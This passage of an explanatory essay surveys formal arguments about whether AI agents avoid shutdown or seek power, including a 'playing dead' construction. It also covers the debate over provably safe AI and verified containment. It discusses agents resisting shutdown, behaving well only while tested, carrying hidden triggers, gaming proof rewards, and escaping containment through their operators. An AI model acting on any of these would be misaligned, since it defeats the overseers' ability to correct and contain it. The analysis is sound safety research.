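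The agent then enters a new part of the environment, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards there, so rearranging them leaves a reward function compatible with training. If the agent can reach and revisit *n* states often enough, at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the compatible reward functions (three quarters for three states) make it avoid shutdown.

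The fraction can be much higher because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this model, but it can collect another state's reward repeatedly. With rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 at every step is worth 50. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in all 24 arrangements, including the six in which shutdown gives 10.

This advantage requires a patient agent, because a state counts towards *n* only if its expected number of visits, discounted by γ, is more than 1. If the agent first reaches a state on the third step and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is 8.1 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.5 at γ = 0.5. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If rewards can be negative, the conclusion can reverse. At γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 at every step adds up to −10, so the agent does better to shut down for a single reward of −5.

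### How learned goals generalise

Thorstad rejects the premise that all compatible reward functions are equally likely. If you came across someone's unattended albino snake, you could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Even if you had never been in this situation, the four choices wouldn't be equally likely, because you have learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

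Under this premise, the learned reward function is like a table in which training sets some entries and the rest are random. A neural network uses the same parameters for familiar and new states, so the premise fails and the figure of three quarters doesn't carry over. A particular system may still avoid shutdown for other reasons.

Systematic generalisation can also go wrong, as it did in CoinRun, where the agent consistently pursued the wrong goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that learned goals can misgeneralise, but replies that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. A language model trained on text about nearly everything is much less likely to confuse a coin with the end of a level. Thorstad also agrees that training may contain too few shutdown requests, in which case a system's response to them has to be tested. In the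 language model experiments described earlier, that response depended heavily on the instructions.

It's also uncertain whether trained systems have a reward function as their goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes Turner's later argument that trained policies don't generally optimise reward, and leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

Another of Thorstad's objections concerns a theorem Thornley published in 2024. Under six conditions on an agent's preferences and planning, the theorem predicts that the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses the button. Thorstad points out that nobody has asked this agent to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A request to stop also gives the agent evidence that people expect it to do harm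 if it continues.

The example with states A, B and C also has no request to stop, but adding one wouldn't change the count. An agent that has just been ordered to shut down would still do best to disobey under 18 of the 24 arrangements, because rearranging the rewards doesn't take into account any connection between the order and the value of obeying it. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if training has given the agent some concern for people's wishes or for the harm they warn about. Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes advanced agents will lack such concern has to argue for that assumption.

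### Counting sheep, and an argument without counting

Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with nine harmless states, in each of which the agent can only count sheep in a different way. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. There are now 12 states where it can stay, and the highest reward falls on one of the nine in 75 percent of arrangements. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions now make it optimal for the agent to enter the sheep-counting states and remain there.

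Thorstad calls this region Dreamland and uses it to pose a dilemma. If the number of states predicts behaviour, designers can prevent shutdown avoidance by adding states. If a sensible agent would see the nine states as practically the same, the number of states is not a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

This is a serious problem for the counting argument. A defender could answer that most goals concern the outside world, which an agent can change in many ways while it is running but cannot change by counting sheep. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

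Thorstad also objects that an agent pursues its own goals, not rearranged versions of them. If someone would help an old lady across the street, the number of ways to harm her doesn't make them more likely to do so. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They note that their count weights every arrangement equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

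Even if the theorems correctly predict that agents will avoid shutdown, they don't show that agents will try to take control from humanity. As Turner and colleagues use the term, an agent that wants to save whales "seeks power" when it puts itself in a better position to save them. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence that avoids the sheep problem. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. If a running agent can bring about whatever would follow its shutdown by doing nothing, then staying on gives it every option it would have had after shutdown, and probably more. This remains true when Dreamland is added, because a running agent can also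 count sheep. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick the strictly larger set of options. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent picks it with probability one and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

The argument assumes that an agent can stay on without giving anything up. If it has to break a rule or use up resources to stay on, it loses some options, and Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs. These trade-offs can make it impossible to say which choice gives the agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and make the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each choice for two agents.

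| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent happy with any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. The prediction that agents will seek power is most informative for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative where many powerful agents compete.

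Tarsney also remarks that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is true, but the theorem doesn't establish such a probability for real agents, because Tarsney doesn't argue that their goals are random.

### Does an agent that accepts shutdown stay that way?

Developers may be able to test whether an agent accepts shutdown in one environment and then deploy it in a slightly different one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether the agent will still accept shutdown there. They define a set of safe states, such as shutdown, that an agent can't leave after entering.

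Their first case covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Two states are similar if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. With one choice of weights, the distance between them is

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\big|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)\big|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(s_1,a),P(s_2,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here *W* is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that we must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Two MDPs are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other, even if they have different numbers of states.

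Suppose every policy within 0.2 of the optimal value in an MDP reaches a safe state within 50 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within 0.1 of optimal reaches one within 51 steps on average, as long as no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one.

That last condition is essential. A standby state could look like shutdown, except that the agent can choose an action with a one in 1,000 chance of putting it back to work. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the distance between standby and shutdown is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But an agent that keeps trying will leave standby after about 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and prove that an arbitrarily small change of this kind can stop every near-optimal policy from ever reaching a safe state. In their construction, every route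 to shutdown leads to the imitation instead, so the construction resembles a faulty off switch as much as a deceptive agent.

Even where the theorem applies, it may not help much. The amount of change it guarantees to be harmless may be extremely small. Computing the distance between two MDPs with random transitions takes time that grows faster than the fifth power of the number of states. The definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a long time and still count as safe if it eventually stops. For example, few people would call it a solution to add a one in a million chance of shutdown to every step, though this would make any agent stop within a million steps on average.

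The second case covers a fixed policy, such as a trained language model. The state is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the network, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are tokens, and safety is the probability that the model eventually reaches a safe state. Deployment may shift the embeddings, for example because users phrase their requests differently, and may change what happens after each token. Gunter and colleagues measure the total change as

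$$\Delta=\tfrac12\,|S|\,b\,\|\delta S\|_1+\|\delta T\|_1,$$

where |*S*| is the number of states, *b* limits how quickly the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves, and the other two terms add up all the movements of the embeddings and all the changes in transition probabilities. They prove that for small enough changes, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by less than

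$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|\,\Delta.$$

The number λ is close to 1 when the model takes a long time to shut down. Safety can't collapse suddenly under this measure, because a small enough change can't remove an existing route to shutdown. It can improve suddenly, though, because even a tiny chance of shutdown at every step makes shutdown certain eventually.

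With realistic numbers, the bound gives almost no assurance. If the model has a 1 percent chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.99, and with a single safe state the bound multiplies Δ by 10,100. To guarantee that safety falls by at most one percentage point, Δ must be below about one in a million. With a million states and *b* = 1, this means the embeddings can move by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ each on average, which is less than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1. A language model would typically have far more than a million states.

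Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to matter in practice, and suggest experiments to check whether agents stay safe under larger changes. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will lie further apart. Developers can measure that distance, so they could at least detect when a model has started to treat tests differently.

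## How far to trust formal results about alignment: the dispute

Researchers disagree about how much weight formal results about alignment deserve. Gunter and colleagues doubted that their own bound would matter in practice. Some researchers think mathematical proof is the only assurance strong enough for very capable AI. Critics reply that the hard part is writing down an adequate model of the world and an adequate definition of harm, and that nobody can do either. Others use theorems mainly to learn what a training method rewards and which assumptions to test.

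### The case for requiring proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the warehouse robot, these could be the MDP, the rule "never enter the fallen state", and a program that searches backwards from that state.

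The evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also allow more behaviors than the real world can produce, as a shield's abstraction does.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this level of assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer can also build a model with a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though 95 percent confidence in that rate takes about three million safe miles. The estimate also holds only under the same conditions, and other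 drivers may start to behave more aggressively around the car. A system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

Supporters of formal proof compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. But this history supports good models more than it supports proof, since engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin without proving that a bridge can't fall.

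Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their view, people don't have to understand the AI because they can require it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. For instance, a DNA synthesis machine would not run without such a proof.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that analyzes a neural network that has learned to add and writes Python code for the algorithm it finds. A verification tool then proves that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but thinks it makes a ban on AGI without quantitative safety bounds easier to defend. The proof is about the extracted code, so it helps only if developers run that code instead of the network or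 can show that the two always agree.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to build these components, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

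ARIA has since cancelled the programme's plan to fund a team to train specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof, then dropped a planned funding round for systems that act in the physical world. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, events had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann became director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

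ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for this work, describes eight-week sprints that let teams keep adjusting their ambitions. The programme ends in late 2027. ARIA says it believes in the original vision as much as before, and Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools mature. Still, the cancelled round was meant to test the programme's boldest claim, that AI can act in the physical world under a quantitative guarantee.

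Theoretical work still aims to cover more than small discrete models. Ammann wants a common language for models whose states need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. Ordinary proofs may be infeasible for systems with neural controllers, so Ammann proposes certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check.

The warehouse robot shows how a certificate works. Suppose it works on the floor and retreats from the ledge, and one retreat in a hundred ends in a fall. We give each state a score *B*, with 0 for the floor, 1/110 for the ledge and 1 for fallen. The expected score after one step is

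$$\text{from the floor: } 0.1\times\tfrac1{110}=0+\tfrac1{1100},\qquad \text{from the ledge: } 0.01\times 1=\tfrac1{110}+\tfrac1{1100}.$$

The expected score therefore never rises by more than 1/1100 per step. A robot that starts on the floor has an expected score of at most 100/1100 after 100 steps. Since a fallen robot scores 1, its chance of having fallen by then is at most 9.1 percent. Finding the scores takes some thought, but anyone can check them with a little arithmetic. In a continuous space, *B* becomes a function, perhaps a neural network, and the verifier has to check the inequality at every point.

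### When the world model is wrong

The calculation uses the model's failure rate. If 2 percent of retreats actually end in a fall, the robot has about a 17 percent chance of falling within 100 steps, but the certificate still passes the check.

Proponents reply that designers can deliberately make the model cautious. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the aim as models that "soundly over approximate" the real system. If the designers know only that retreats fail at most 3 percent of the time, they can build a certificate for that rate, which guarantees that the chance of a fall is at most 27 percent. That bound is correct but may be too weak to be useful. Ammann also suggests monitoring whether observations fit the model while the system is running. That would help if the robot's wheels started slipping before it fell. But if nothing unusual precedes a fall, the monitor can detect that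 the model is wrong only from the falls themselves.

Whether designers can bound the error depends on what they are modeling. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes and add a margin. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This objection is weak for warehouse robots, which don't depend on undiscovered physics. Goertzel's more serious doubt is that a design that provably keeps its original goal might need too much computation for anyone to build.

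Biology is much harder to model than braking. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving DNA sequences safe would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what a large share of human RNA does. The speaker adds that the calculations would need quantum chemistry. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of cells.

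A cautious model partly avoids this problem. We could prove, without simulating a human body, that a synthesis machine's software always refuses any sequence that isn't on an approved list. But the proof wouldn't show that the approved sequences are harmless, which biologists would still have to determine, and a short list would block a lot of useful research.

The specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise, although theoretical definitions exist. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a distribution over them. Using several reduces the damage from a mistake in any one, but they may all omit the same thing. If the specifications are learned, an optimiser can find their mistakes, as it can with the cost model in Safe RLHF.

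Ammann's plan also funds research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. This research matters for legitimacy, but a community can agree that an AI must not manipulate anyone and still be unable to express "manipulate" as a formula.

### Proof has become cheap

Until recently, the work required to write proofs was a strong objection in itself. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would make proof writing increasingly routine. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that language models suit the task even though they make things up, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is invalid, so a mistake only means another attempt.

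Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by September of that year, Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, including 29,500 intermediate results.

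A similar advance for software came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, from a project with the company Theorem. By comparison, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each compiled test program exits normally on *every* input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180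 million lines and reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The comparison is slightly unfair to seL4, whose proof shows that the code matches its specification exactly, while most of the new proofs show only that programs don't crash. Even so, the new proofs cost far less.

A library can receive more than 10^150,000,000 different inputs of this size, far more than the number of contexts GPT-3 can read, so the number of cases doesn't rule out a proof. A program typically handles a long input in a loop that applies the same few rules to each part, so one argument about the loop can cover every input. A neural network's weights determine its output as fully as code determines a program's, but learned weights rarely have such a regular structure, which is why even the small collision avoidance networks were hard to verify.

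Software also has an unusually good world model. Engineers designed the processor's instructions and documented what each one does, and one model of the processor and operating system works for all 123 libraries. The specification is easy too, because everyone agrees that a crash is bad. The model still leaves some things out, and OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code at run time) and hardware faults.

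Even for software, it is difficult to specify correct behavior beyond not crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break the implicit rules for how a program should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. If a banking program shows one customer another customer's statement, for example, nothing crashes. To prove that this can't happen, someone first has to write down who is allowed to see which statements.

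AI can write specifications as well, but not yet reliably. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* a natural number without flagging it. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. In another test they cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The software accepted 89.5 percent of them, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning.

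ARIA argues that AI systems find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The AI can't fake the proof, but if it also writes the statement to be proved, it can choose an easier one. Tolmach and Klaus point out that rewarding an agent for completed proofs gives it a reason to do so.

When proofs are easy to produce, it becomes practical to check far more designs for learned agents and to repeat the proof whenever the code changes. Easier proofs may also help researchers find certificates for neural controllers. But they won't show how often a robot's retreat fails or how people will respond to an AI's advice.

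### Proving something simpler than the agent

Tegmark and Omohundro's best answer to the complexity of AI is to prove properties of its surroundings. Shielding already takes this approach with robots. For a language-model agent, engineers could prove that the operating system lets it open network connections only through one gateway. The proof would hold however capable the agent was, if the hardware worked as modelled and the gateway was the only way out.

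There is good evidence that this kind of protection can work. Ammann notes that in HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Power grids and air traffic control increasingly use the internet for connections that once had their own wires, and Dalrymple suggests protecting them with a verified firewall, which would not require a theory of what an attacking AI wants.

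However, the proof covers only what the component controls. An agent that can't open a connection may still persuade its operator to open one. The gateway can also pass on a correctly formatted message that contains terrible advice. Designers could narrow the channel, for example by letting the agent answer only yes or no, but the agent would then lose most of its usefulness. *Formal Verification is Overrated* therefore welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. It also expects AI restricted to such tools to lose out to generally capable systems.

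Proponents can reply that containment doesn't have to solve everything. If it reliably prevents an agent from copying itself to another computer, researchers can study the agent's advice at less risk. That seems right, and it makes the containment component a better target for proof than the agent. But accepting this reply also means giving up the claim that the agent as a whole is provably safe.

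### Partial guarantees and false confidence

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal methods but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and everything the proof assumes. Anyone can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but a claim about all inputs is harder to assess because one mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undermine it. Readers used to rely on the reputation of a few specialists and on years of peer review, but AI now produces such claims too quickly for that.

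Suppose software faults cause a fifth of a warehouse's robot accidents, and a proof eliminates all of them, so accidents fall by 20 percent. If the manager then sees the words "formally verified" and doubles the hours the robots work around people, accidents will be 60 percent higher than before the proof. The proof is still correct and useful, but the manager mistakenly applied it to the other four-fifths of the risk.

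Proponents of guaranteed safety acknowledge this danger. Their definition requires an explicit world model and specification, so the assumptions are at least open to criticism. ARIA's 2026 *Safeguarded AI* funding call invited teams to attack verified systems as well as teams to build them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that partial safeguards can be combined. If two independent safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. But two checkers based on the same language model are unlikely to be independent.

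Partial guarantees also protect better against accidents than against attackers. Removing nine of ten equally likely causes prevents 90 percent of accidents. An attacker who can find the tenth route will take it, unless it is much harder to exploit or easier to monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same point against testing, since an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, but it applies equally to a proof with a gap in its model.

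### Theorems as guides to design

A more modest view is that formal work is valuable even when it doesn't end in a guarantee. Tolmach and Klaus come close to this view for software. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model formalise the code of one of Anthropic's developer tools and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They say formalising code gets such results because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions, but they caution that it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

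Theorems about learning agents can help in the same way, even if their bounds are vacuous. Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Leike and colleagues used it to decide what to compare in their gridworlds. In Simchowitz and colleagues' counterexample, failure comes from missing data about recovery, a cause worth testing for in ordinary robots.

Theory can also be a poor guide to choosing an algorithm. Choosing Constrained Policy Optimization for Safety Gym because of its bound would have been a mistake, so designers still have to compare algorithms experimentally.

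Proponents of proof object that experiments may not be enough for very capable systems, which might recognise when they are being tested, and that some failures may be too severe to learn from. These are good reasons to want guarantees that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as verified containment. They give less support to theorems about the agent's own goals, because developers would still need evidence that the deployed agent has the goals the theorem assumes.
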